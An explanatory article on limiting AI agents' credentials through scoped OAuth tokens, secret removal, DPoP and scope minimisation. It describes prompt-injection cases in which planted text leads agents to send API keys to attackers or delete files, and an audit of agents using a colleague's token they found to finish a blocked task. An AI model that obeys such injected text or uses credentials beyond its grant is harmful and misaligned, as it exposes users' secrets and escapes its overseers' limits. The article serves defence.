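# Scoped tokens and secret removal for AI agents that use tools

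## How agents come to hold credentials and what those credentials reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Many of these actions take place on outside services, such as code hosts, cloud providers, databases and mail systems. These services act only on requests that include a credential, which is any secret the service accepts as proof of authority. People often use passwords, but programs more often use API keys or tokens. An API key is a long string that a service issues so that software can call its programming interface (API). A token is a string that represents a particular grant of access. Most API keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, without further proof of identity, and a token that works this way is called a bearer token.

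An agent that holds a credential can do whatever the service allows with that credential, whether or not anyone intended the agent to have that much access. Two techniques can limit this access. Scoped tokens permit only a few named operations, and ideally each tool gets its own token. Secret removal keeps credentials out of the environment where the agent's commands run, so those commands cannot read or copy them. How much either technique helps depends on where the credentials are during an ordinary tool call.

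### One tool call from end to end

The program around the model is the agent harness. It runs the model's tool calls, starts commands and returns their results. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper on defending software-engineering agents, describes the work as a cycle in which the model reasons about the next step and selects the next tool calls. For a coding agent about to push a change to a code host, one turn goes roughly like this:

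1. The harness sends the conversation so far to the company that runs the model. This request already carries a credential, the model-provider key, without which the agent cannot run at all.
2. The model returns text. Part of it is a tool call: the name of a tool, here the shell, and its arguments, here the command `git push`. The text contains no credential and needs none.
3. The harness starts the command as a new process. By default the process receives a copy of the harness's environment variables, which are named text values that an operating system hands to a program when it starts. Developers often keep credentials there, under names like `GITHUB_TOKEN`.
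4. The command finds a credential, in a variable or in a file in the user's home directory, and attaches it to a request to the code host.
5. The code host checks the credential, looks up what it permits, and performs or refuses the operation. A valid bearer token looks the same to it whether the user, the agent or a thief sent it.
6. The harness adds the command's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. If the command printed its environment, the secrets are now in the conversation too, and in any log of it.

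Many harnesses run commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area (often a container) that limits which files and network addresses a process can use. A sandbox does not by itself remove credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent in a container whose environment variables hold API keys. Every shell command the agent starts can read those keys. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the repository's documentation that gets the agent to send the keys to the attacker, without exploiting a software vulnerability.

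Tool calls can also go to a tool server. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Now any compliant application can call any compliant server. An MCP server is a small program that offers a list of tools with typed inputs, such as one that opens an issue given a title and a text. It turns each call into a request to the service behind it. Logging in to that service is one of the server's core jobs, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, so the server normally holds the credential. The harness sends a tool name and arguments, and the server attaches the secret to its request and returns only the result.

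That is better than step 3, at least in principle. But Li and colleagues also note that MCP servers may run on the user's machine with the user's access. A shell command on that machine can then often read the server's token from its configuration file. In hosted products, the secret is stored remotely. When a customer connects a security application to Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft stores the customer's password, API key or client secret on its servers, according to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*.

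### How people set agents up

People rarely list what a coding agent should be able to do on each service. The agent starts in a developer's terminal and inherits the credentials there. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), these usually include an SSH key for logging in to remote machines, a GitHub personal access token, a cloud provider's login profile, and a token for publishing packages. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) observes that an agent on a personal laptop has the user's access permissions and can use the user's logins.

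MCP servers get their credentials more deliberately, though not much more safely. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes two common methods. The user either writes an API key into a configuration file, from which the host application passes it to the server as an environment variable or command-line argument, or types the key into the chat and relies on the model to pass it along. Both methods leave copies of the key behind. On macOS, every user and process on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file and the conversation logs of Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors. These observations date from April 2025 and apply to particular versions, and vendors may have tightened the permissions since.

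*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a widely cited study from the security company Astrix, collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and found that 88% of the MCP servers in them require credentials. About 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, which stay valid for a long time and are seldom replaced. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. 79% of the API keys reach the server through plain environment variables.

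Those figures are less exact than they look, because a language model classified the servers from their repositories' README files without checking the code. It could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer doubts its yes-or-no judgement on whether a server needs credentials at all. Roughly 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the base is probably nearer 3,700 servers than 5,200. Astrix also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells credential management for agents. Even if every server of unknown type used OAuth, though, OAuth's share would be about 35%, still well below that of static secrets, so the main comparison mostly holds.

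GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) measures the secrets that people publish by accident. The company scanned public GitHub and found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files in 2025. It verified that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when detected. The true number of working secrets could be higher, because many services' keys can't be checked automatically. The scan also doesn't count all MCP users, so it can't show what share of them leak secrets. Google API keys were the most common valid secrets at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. Popular setup guides contribute to the problem by showing the key as a command-line argument inside the configuration file, or a full database address with the username and password in it.

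In late 2025, malicious code known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages for JavaScript developers and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build servers. Each valid secret appeared on average in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches, so clearing one environment variable would leave about seven copies on average.

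### Compromised agents and misbehaving ones

A compromised agent acts for an attacker, typically because of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in data the agent reads. The Japanese trade outlet @IT describes a hypothetical case in which a company connects an agent to its stock system, customer database and mail service by writing three API keys into a `.env` file, a text file from which programs load environment variables. Weeks after a successful demonstration, the agent handles a harmless-looking enquiry and reads outside data containing an instruction to send the credentials in its environment to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction and sends all three keys.

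Some attacks bypass the model. A malicious package that the agent installs runs with the agent's privileges and can search the disk for keys. A malicious tool server can steal keys from the conversation history. Trail of Bits raises this danger for users who paste credentials into the chat.

A misbehaving agent uses authority that nobody meant it to use, often just to get the job done, with no attacker involved. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests for one form of this, in which an agent uses a colleague's token that it found on the machine. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to push a branch and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change), then goes into a two-hour meeting shortly before a hard deadline. The push succeeds, but the agent can't open the pull request. Under the audit's rules, using the colleague's token counts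 as a violation even if anyone on the machine could read it, the colleague would obviously have agreed, and the agent admitted it afterwards. In a published run that passes, an agent built on the model GLM-5.2 searched the environment for a token, then reported the block and told the user how to clear it.

Better training might make the second kind of failure rarer, but it does nothing about a malicious package, and nobody has shown that it reliably stops prompt injection. Limits on the credential work against both, because the service checks the token regardless of why the request was made. A warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) turns this into a test for the whole system, which should stay within its delegated authority even when an attacker controls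 every word of the model's output. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, and their standard is severe, but it is the right one for judging a credential because the credential's limits still apply when every other safeguard has failed.

### Theft and misuse in place

An attacker who gets hold of an agent can copy its credentials. A stolen bearer token works from the attacker's own computer, even long after the agent has stopped, until the token expires or someone revokes it by telling the service to stop accepting it. Revocation can take years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

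An attacker can also leave the credential where it is and have the agent make the harmful request. Dantuluri and Sundi treat theft and this misuse in place as separate threats, and the defences do differ. Misuse in place generally ends when the agent's session ends, and the harness has some chance of detecting or blocking it. Storing the secret where no command can read it makes theft much harder, but the agent can still get the program that holds the secret to make a harmful request. A short credential lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do, while narrow permissions limit the damage from both threats.

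The model-provider key is an awkward case because the harness has to present it on every turn. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* calls the case puzzling because an agent can leak the key it needs to run.

### Two older ideas

Narrow credentials are based on the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

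Misuse in place also has an old name, which comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

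Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's tokens closely fits this description. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and authorises access to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a ticket for that file, which the user didn't have.

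Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't stop users from misdirecting it. At Tymshare, the compiler needed to write only one statistics file but had permission to write to a whole directory. Permission for that file alone would have protected the billing records. As Hardy mentions in passing, the user could still have ruined the statistics file by giving its name to the compiler.

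### Counting reach

To compare one setup with another it helps to have a quantity. Let $R(c)$ be the set of operations that credential $c$ lets its holder perform, each written as a pair of a resource and an action, such as (repository 12, write). The reach of an agent that holds a set $H$ of credentials is the union

$$R(H) = \bigcup_{c \in H} R(c).$$

If the task needs the set $T$, the over-privilege is $R(H) \setminus T$, everything the agent can do that the task doesn't need. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes this as a gap between an agent's mandate and its authority. It lists six patterns that recur in coding-agent deployments, including credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires.

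Dantuluri and Sundi make a similar count in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent (an agent to which another agent had passed part of its task) could reach all 8,100 when it held the main agent's bearer credential, and 1.5 on average when it held a token limited to its sub-task. Both figures are expected, because the bearer credential grants access to everything by design and the limited token grants access only to what the sub-task needs. The test does show that the number of actions within reach grows with the size of the company under the bearer credential, but with the size of the task under the limited token.

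The measure gives equal weight to reading a public repository and deleting a production database. It leaves out what an agent can do without any credential, such as damaging local files. The "blast radius" in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also includes file permissions and network routes. A credential that can create or read other credentials gives the agent their reach too, so the union is too small unless it includes what those credentials reach in turn.

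Limiting what an agent's credentials reach can also make the agent less effective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. This is a single anecdote, but it is plausible, and it is a reason to treat read and write permissions separately.

A running example, invented for the purpose, makes the counting concrete. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in one repository. The agent starts in the developer's usual environment and holds five credentials:

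| Credential | What it permits | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting token | Read and write on 40 repositories | 80 |
| Cloud key | Read and write in 3 accounts | 6 |
| Database password | Read and write on 1 database | 2 |
| Mail token | Read and send from 1 mailbox | 2 |
| Model-provider key | Send requests to the model | 1 |
| **Total** | | **91** |

No pair appears twice, so the union is the sum. The task needs two pairs, read and write on the repository with the broken test, and the harness needs one, for the model. The other 88 are over-privilege. The code-hosting token accounts for 78 of those, so it is the obvious place to start cutting, although the six pairs on the cloud accounts might well be more useful to a thief.

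## What an OAuth token permits and how a service enforces it

The developer in the running example can narrow the code-hosting token only as far as the code host allows. Many services issue limited tokens through OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), also known as RFC 6749, defines OAuth 2.0, the version now in use. Before OAuth, a user who had given several programs the same password could shut one out only by changing the password, which shut out the others too. An unrestricted API key that several tools share has the same problem.

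OAuth distinguishes four parties. The resource owner is usually the user. The client is the program that requests access. In the example below, the client is the harness, though a tool server can also be the client. The authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. The resource server, called "the service" below, holds the data and answers API calls. One company often runs both servers.

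OAuth's security advice has changed a good deal since 2012. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) revised it in January 2025 after years of attacks on real deployments. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), a draft, would revise it further to cover threats that researchers discovered later.

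### From the user's consent to the API call

Suppose an invented code host offers scopes that name a single repository, and the agent has to fix a test in repository 12. The harness sends the user's browser to the authorization server with this request, broken into lines for reading:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=test-fixer
    &scope=repo12%3Aread%20repo12%3Awrite
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fapi.code.example
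    &state=8fk2Qx
    &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
    &code_challenge_method=S256 HTTP/1.1
Host: login.code.example
```

The `scope` line lists the two requested permissions, read and write on repository 12 (`%3A` and `%20` stand for a colon and a space). The `resource` line identifies the service the token is meant for. The two `code_challenge` lines belong to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), an addition to OAuth that protects against theft in the steps below.

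1. Before sending the request, the harness generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it. It applies the hash function SHA-256 to the verifier and puts the result, the challenge, into the request. Nobody can feasibly work back from the challenge to the verifier.
2. The user logs in at the authorization server, which shows the requested scopes and asks for approval. The harness never sees the password.
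3. If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. The reply repeats the `state` value so that the harness can match it to its own request.
4. The harness sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server, bypassing the browser. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the first request.
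5. If they match, the server returns an access token and usually its lifetime in seconds. It may add a refresh token, which the harness can later exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
6. The harness calls the service with the access token in a header, `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token.
7. The service checks the token and performs or refuses the operation.

The code needs protection because it passes through the browser, where it can end up in the history or a log. A thief who finds it there can't redeem it because they lack the verifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues require PKCE for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as a harness on a laptop, and recommend it for most others. If a server treats PKCE as optional, an attacker can start a flow without a challenge and plant the resulting code in the victim's session, so that the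 victim's client works on the attacker's account. To prevent this, the server has to refuse a verifier if the flow began without a challenge. PKCE doesn't protect the access token once the harness has it.

The authorization server can grant less than the client requested, but it must then report the scopes it granted. If a harness leaves out the `scope` line, the server either rejects the request or applies a default chosen by the service. Scope strings have no common meaning across services. The companion standard on bearer tokens, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012), notes that no central registry of scopes exists. A `read` scope may cover one folder on one service and a whole account on another.

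### What the service checks

The client normally treats an access token as an opaque string. For the service, the string is either a reference to a stored record or a signed text that contains the details of the grant. A signed token for the example might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.code.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "test-fixer",
  "aud": "api.code.example",
  "scope": "repo12:read repo12:write",
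  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "jti": "a91f-0c3e",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..." }
}
```

The host names here omit the prefix that a real token would include. `iss` is the authorization server that issued the token, `sub` is the user, and `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token. `iat` and `exp` are the issue and expiry times, an hour apart, in seconds since 1970. `jti` is a serial number. `cnf`, which most bearer tokens lack, holds the fingerprint of a cryptographic key that the client must possess.

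The service runs a series of checks on each request. Jones and Hardt specify status code 401 for an invalid token and 403 for a valid token with too little scope.

| The service checks that | Field | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| An authorization server it trusts signed the token | `iss` and the signature | 401 |
| The token has not expired | `exp` | 401 |
| Nobody has revoked the token | `jti` | 401 |
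| The token names this service | `aud` | 401 |
| The caller holds the matching key | `cnf` | 401 |
| The scopes cover this action on this resource | `scope` | 403 |
| The user has the right to do this | `sub` | Usually 403 |

A request to write a file in repository 12 passes every row. If the agent tries to write to repository 7 with the same token, it fails at the scope check and gets a reply like this one:

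```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="repo7:write"
```

The reply may name the scope the request needed, as it does here. This is convenient for ordinary software, but it is risky if an agent harness automatically asks the user for whatever scope the reply names. A hijacked agent can then trigger one consent page after another until the user approves one out of habit.

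The last two rows of the table give a formula for the reach of a token that one service accepts. Let $S$ be the token's scopes, $P(S)$ the resource-action pairs to which the service maps those scopes, and $U$ the pairs that the user may perform. Then

$$R(c) = P(S) \cap U.$$

GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* gives an example of how a token's scope and its user's own permissions together limit access. An application may hold a token with the scope `admin:org`, which covers managing an organisation, but it gains no administrative access if its user doesn't own the organisation. The same scope can therefore be dangerous when an agent acts for an administrator, even if it is harmless when the agent acts for a new employee.

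Lodderstedt and colleagues require the service to check audience, action and resource on every request. A check made only when a connection opens can miss a later revocation. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) cites a vulnerability in the code host GitLab, where long-running connections went on accepting personal access tokens after their owners had revoked them. A service can also miss a revocation if it relies only on a signed token's signature. It can verify the signature without contacting the authorization server, so it doesn't learn that the token has been revoked and accepts it until it expires.

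### Four ways to narrow a token

Scopes and audience limit which operations a token permits. Expiry limits when the token works for those operations, and sender constraint limits who can use it.

Scopes limit the damage whether a token is stolen or misused by the agent that holds it, since a token with read access to repository 12 doesn't let any holder delete a branch. But they don't stop harmful requests that they permit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service can't distinguish one action taken with a token from any other that its scope permits. For example, a hijacked agent with write access to repository 12 can put a backdoor there.

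The audience limits where a token works. Suppose a user sets up an agent to use a mail service but enters the address of an attacker's imitation. The agent sends its token there, and the attacker presents it to the real service. To prevent this, the client specifies the exact address it intends to call in the `resource` parameter, defined in RFC 8707, and the authorization server writes that address into the token as its audience. The real service then refuses the token because its audience is the imitation's address. An authorization server that knows the addresses of all its services can also refuse to issue the token.

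Audience restriction also limits the damage from a break-in at a legitimate service. An attacker who reads that service's logs may find access tokens, and without an audience those tokens might work at other services too. Audience restriction requires the client to have a separate token for each service. This adds bookkeeping for an agent with many tools, but it also encourages per-tool credentials, which are worth having anyway. Audience restriction does not stop a harmful request that the agent sends to the right service.

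Expiry limits how long a stolen access token is useful. The sample token responses in both 2012 standards set a lifetime of one hour. Louck and colleagues object that Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents sets no strict maximum token lifetime, so a leaked token might work for hours or days. For sensitive operations such as payments, they propose lifetimes between 30 seconds and five minutes, or expiry after a single use.

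Within a session, a short lifetime achieves much less. A hijacked agent running a script that takes a tenth of a second per request could make one request for each of the 80 pairs that the code-hosting token permits in eight seconds, before even a 30-second token expires. If a legitimate task outlasts the token, the harness renews the token, and the hijacked agent gets the new one too. Single use is a stronger limit because it caps the number of requests, but it suits a payment far better than a coding task that makes hundreds of calls.

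A stolen refresh token can undo most of the protection that a one-hour limit on access tokens gives against theft. The refresh token carries the whole grant the user approved, and it usually lasts much longer than an access token. If the harness saves it in a file that the agent's commands can read, a thief can take it and keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to protect the refresh tokens of public clients, either by tying them to a key or by rotation. With rotation, each renewal returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the harness use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails because the first invalidated the token. The server has no way to distinguish the thief from the harness, so it revokes the current refresh token and the user has to log in again.

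Rotation works well for an application that runs every day, but an agent may finish its task and never renew again. The thief and the agent then never both use the same refresh token, so the theft stays hidden. A rule that cancels unused refresh tokens doesn't help either, since the thief is using this one. A harness can avoid the problem by revoking the refresh token when the task ends, or by never requesting one for a short task. If it does need one, it can keep the refresh token away from the agent's commands and use it to obtain access tokens with fewer scopes, which OAuth allows.

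Sender constraint limits who can use a token. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 defines:

1. The client creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token, in the `cnf` field of the sample above.
3. For each API call, the client signs a short proof with the private key. The proof contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
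4. The service verifies the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint, and rejects a proof that it has seen before.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof, but copying the private key too is easy when both are stored in the same home directory. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a hardware or software security module that signs on request and never releases it. An attacker on the machine can still obtain signatures while the client is running, but not after it shuts down. Mutual TLS, an alternative to DPoP, ties the token to the certificate the client uses to set up its encrypted connection.

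Sender constraint does almost nothing to stop an agent from misusing its access from within its own harness, because the harness holds the key and signs the agent's requests, including those prompted by an attacker's hidden text. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, so it doesn't verify what the agent writes.

### GitHub's broad and narrow tokens

The invented code host offered scopes for a single repository, but GitHub's scopes for OAuth apps are much coarser. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, including read and write access to code, invitations, collaborators, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems). It also covers some resources that belong to organisations, such as projects and team memberships. The narrower `public_repo` scope excludes private repositories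 but still allows writing to public ones.

GitHub has no OAuth scope that gives read-only access to source code. It also says that an OAuth app requests repositories "on a user-wide level", so the user can't limit access to a single repository. The code-search company Sourcegraph has an integration that always requests `repo`. Its help page lists reading public and private repositories among the permissions obtained this way, but by GitHub's definition the same token can also write to them. An agent that only reviews code would also get a token that can write to it.

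A few dangerous operations do have their own scopes. Deleting a repository requires `delete_repo`, and adding or changing the files that control automated builds generally requires `workflow`. A separate `workflow` scope makes sense because those files can expose another token with different permissions. Users can also remove scopes from a token after the app has received it, so the app should expect to lose access. But users can grant more access than they expect. If an organisation has not restricted OAuth apps, an app that a member authorises for a personal account also automatically gets access to the organisation's resources.

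GitHub offers two narrower alternatives. A user can create a fine-grained personal access token, choosing the repositories it covers and setting individual permissions to read or write. A GitHub App is a separately registered integration that an account owner installs on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. GitHub advises developers to consider a GitHub App instead of an OAuth app because GitHub App permissions give more control. Sourcegraph notes that when a user logs in through a GitHub App, the resulting token reaches only repositories to which the app has explicit access.

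In the running example, where the developer can reach 40 repositories and the task concerns one, the options compare as follows:

| Token | Repositories | Access to code | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with the scope `repo` | All 40 | Read and write together | 80 |
| Fine-grained personal access token | The one chosen | Read, or read and write | 1 or 2 |
| GitHub App token | The one where the app is installed | Read, or read and write | 1 or 2 |

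The count of 80 understates the breadth of the `repo` scope because it covers only reading and writing repositories. The scope also lets a holder add collaborators and webhooks, which can outlast the token. An attacker who uses a stolen token to add an accomplice as a collaborator no longer needs the token. A GitHub App can also have too much access if its owner installs it on every repository for convenience, and choosing its permissions is a separate problem.

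The type of credential sometimes matters as much as its scopes. Darktrace, a security company, tested Anthropic's Claude platform and found that a standard API key gave access to the platform's memory stores, but OAuth credentials did not, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*. Memory stores are text files that agents keep between sessions. Darktrace tested only this platform, and an OAuth token may well allow as much access as an API key on other platforms. The finding is still a good reason to check what a model-provider key gives access to besides the model.

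### Why the service has to enforce the limit

Harness developers can restrict an agent more easily by leaving a tool off the list that the model sees. If the list contains no tool for deleting a branch, the model can't call one. But the harness's token still permits the deletion. If the agent also has a shell, it can send the request directly to the code host with one command, and the host will accept it because the token is valid. A malicious package that finds the token can also bypass the tool list.

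The tool list appears in neither $P(S)$ nor $U$. Hiding tools is still useful because it prevents a model from picking the wrong one by mistake. It works as a security boundary only if every path from the agent to the service runs through the program that enforces the list, and if no command can read the token.

OAuth's designers faced a similar choice about audience. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise against having an authorization server publish a list of legitimate services and trusting each client to send its tokens only to those services. They prefer to place as much of the security logic as possible on the servers, because research on OAuth has repeatedly found clients that omit security checks or get them wrong, and clients far outnumber servers. The argument is stronger for agents, since an attacker may control what the client's model asks for.

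Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what the service's check contributes. The experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios in which an agent works with files, a calendar, mail or payments and reads text containing an attacker's instruction. In one typical case, a user asks for a summary of a file and the text tells the model to delete it. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each ran every attacked scenario ten times. After a model had read the text and chosen its next request, the test system froze that request and submitted it to the service under four conditions, resetting the service's data each time:

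- a token with a valid signature and audience but no limit on actions or resources;
- a token limited to the actions and resources of the task;
- the limited token with DPoP added;
- the limits of the task, enforced by a separate policy program called Open Policy Agent.

If a model runs afresh under each token, it may try to delete the file in one run and ignore the instruction in the next, so a difference in harm might come from chance. Replaying one request removed this ambiguity, which affects many comparisons of defences, because only the service's response changed.

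The models chose 2,054 requests outside their task. Under the broad token, the service executed 1,649 of them. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to scoping, so Hagverdiyev rightly doesn't credit scoping with stopping them. The share of valid decisions that led to a harmful execution under this token ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under each of the three limited conditions, the service executed none of the 2,054 requests, and the limits blocked no request that the task permitted.

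A correct check should produce a result of zero, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The researcher supplied the right scopes for each task in advance, and choosing them is the hard part in practice. The figures also come from small models and invented data, so they don't predict how often a current commercial agent would misbehave. The more useful result is that the same models made the same bad choices under every token. A service can therefore contain a hijacked agent even if the model is no more resistant to hijacking.

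In the same experiment, sender constraint through DPoP prevented no harmful execution that the scopes hadn't already prevented. This fits how DPoP works, because the test system signed the requests that the hijacked models had chosen. The DPoP implementation behaved correctly in all eight of a separate set of tests, which included a stolen token without its private key and a replayed proof. There is good reason to adopt DPoP if the main concern is tokens being stolen from a laptop, but scopes should come first where the main concern is prompt injection.

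Blocking a call at the service doesn't complete the user's task. After a refusal, each model got one more decision. With the limited token alone, the share of safe decisions ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. A decision counted as safe if the model took a permitted action that succeeded or called no tool, so even 100% doesn't show that the agent completed the task. No model executed a harmful action on this second attempt, but many of the unsafe or unusable answers would leave the task unfinished.

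In the running example, the developer replaces the broad code-hosting token with one for the repository that contains the failing test. Its reach falls from 80 pairs to 2, and the agent's total falls from 91 to

$$2 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 13.$$

The task and the harness still need three of these 13 pairs, so over-privilege drops from 88 to 10. The ten excess pairs belong to the cloud key, the database password and the mail token, none of which the task requires. Adding a one-hour expiry or DPoP would leave the total at 13, because neither changes which operations the token permits. The count of one pair for the model-provider key may be too low if that key also gives access to stored files, as the standard key in Darktrace's test did.

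## Finding the smallest set of scopes for a task

The developer in the running example can choose scopes by hand, because the task concerns one repository and the invented code host has only two scopes for it. The choice is harder on real services. Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 API methods, where a method is one operation that a program can call, such as sending a message. Slack has 84 scopes for 247 methods. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts and describes a system that works out the scopes automatically. The system looks for the set of scopes with the lowest score on a single measure, but on real services a task can have several sufficient sets, with none clearly the smallest.

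### The problem stated formally

Let $T$ be the set of operations that a task needs. Each scope $s$ authorises a set of operations $M(s)$. A grant $F$ is a set of scopes, and it reaches the union

$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s).$$

The grant $F$ suffices if $T \subseteq A(F)$. A sufficient grant $F$ is minimal if no sufficient grant $G$ has a strictly smaller reach, $A(G) \subsetneq A(F)$. This notation follows Xu's *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

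$A(F)$ replaces $P(S)$ in the formula for a token's reach, so the user's own permissions still limit what the agent can do. But the operations here are API methods, such as "delete a message", that don't specify a mailbox or repository, because services publish their scope tables that way. The counts below therefore can't be compared with the counts of resource-action pairs in the running example.

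The smallest set of scopes that allows a task can still grant more access than the task needs. For example, an OAuth app that only reviews private code on GitHub has to request the `repo` scope, which also grants write access.

Finding the smallest set is difficult because several scopes often authorise the same operation. Google publishes a list of scopes for each method, and any one scope on the list is enough to call it. Xu found 23,603 Google methods with at least one scope, and 46% of them have more than one. The longest list has 73. A task that makes only a few calls can therefore have a very large number of sets of scopes that would be sufficient.

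### How MiniScope chooses scopes

MiniScope runs between the agent and the services. It holds the user's real credentials and lets a call through only if the user has approved a scope that covers it.

1. MiniScope takes a table of scopes and methods from each service's public documentation.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. The parent of a scope is the smallest scope that authorises all the same methods and at least one more.
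3. The model writes a plan that lists the API calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Scopes that the user granted earlier count as already chosen.
5. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, for this session or once, or refuse.
6. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes and blocks any call outside them.

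A scope's name doesn't reliably show its place in MiniScope's hierarchy. In Google Calendar, `calendar.events.owned` ranks above `calendar.events` because it authorises more methods, although its name suggests a narrower permission that covers only calendars the user owns. The ranking is based on the number of methods, not on how many calendars each method can access. For a user with access to many shared calendars, the scope ranked as broader may therefore be safer.

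The solver in step 4 handles the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable $x_s$ is 1 if the grant includes scope $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation above, the program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} |M(s)|\, x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s:\, m \in M(s)} x_s \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } m \in T.$$

The condition ensures that every call in the plan has at least one scope. A scope's weight is by default the number of methods it authorises, but a developer can use a different weight.

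A simpler method would take the narrowest scope for each call and combine the results. It works if each method has only one line of scopes above it in the hierarchy, but 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods have more than one. A small invented case shows what can go wrong. The task needs $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it authorises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
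| $s_1$ | $m_1$, $x$ | 2 |
| $s_2$ | $m_2$, $z$ | 2 |
| $s_3$ | $m_1$, $m_2$, $y$ | 3 |

The narrowest scope for $m_1$ is $s_1$, and for $m_2$ it is $s_2$. Together they reach $2 + 2 = 4$ operations. The solver returns $s_3$ instead because it reaches only three.

The simpler method, taking the narrowest option at every step, may rarely do much harm on Google's services. Xu generated 23,448 workflows of two to eight calls, with each workflow using a single Google API. The method found the smallest set of scopes for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of them.

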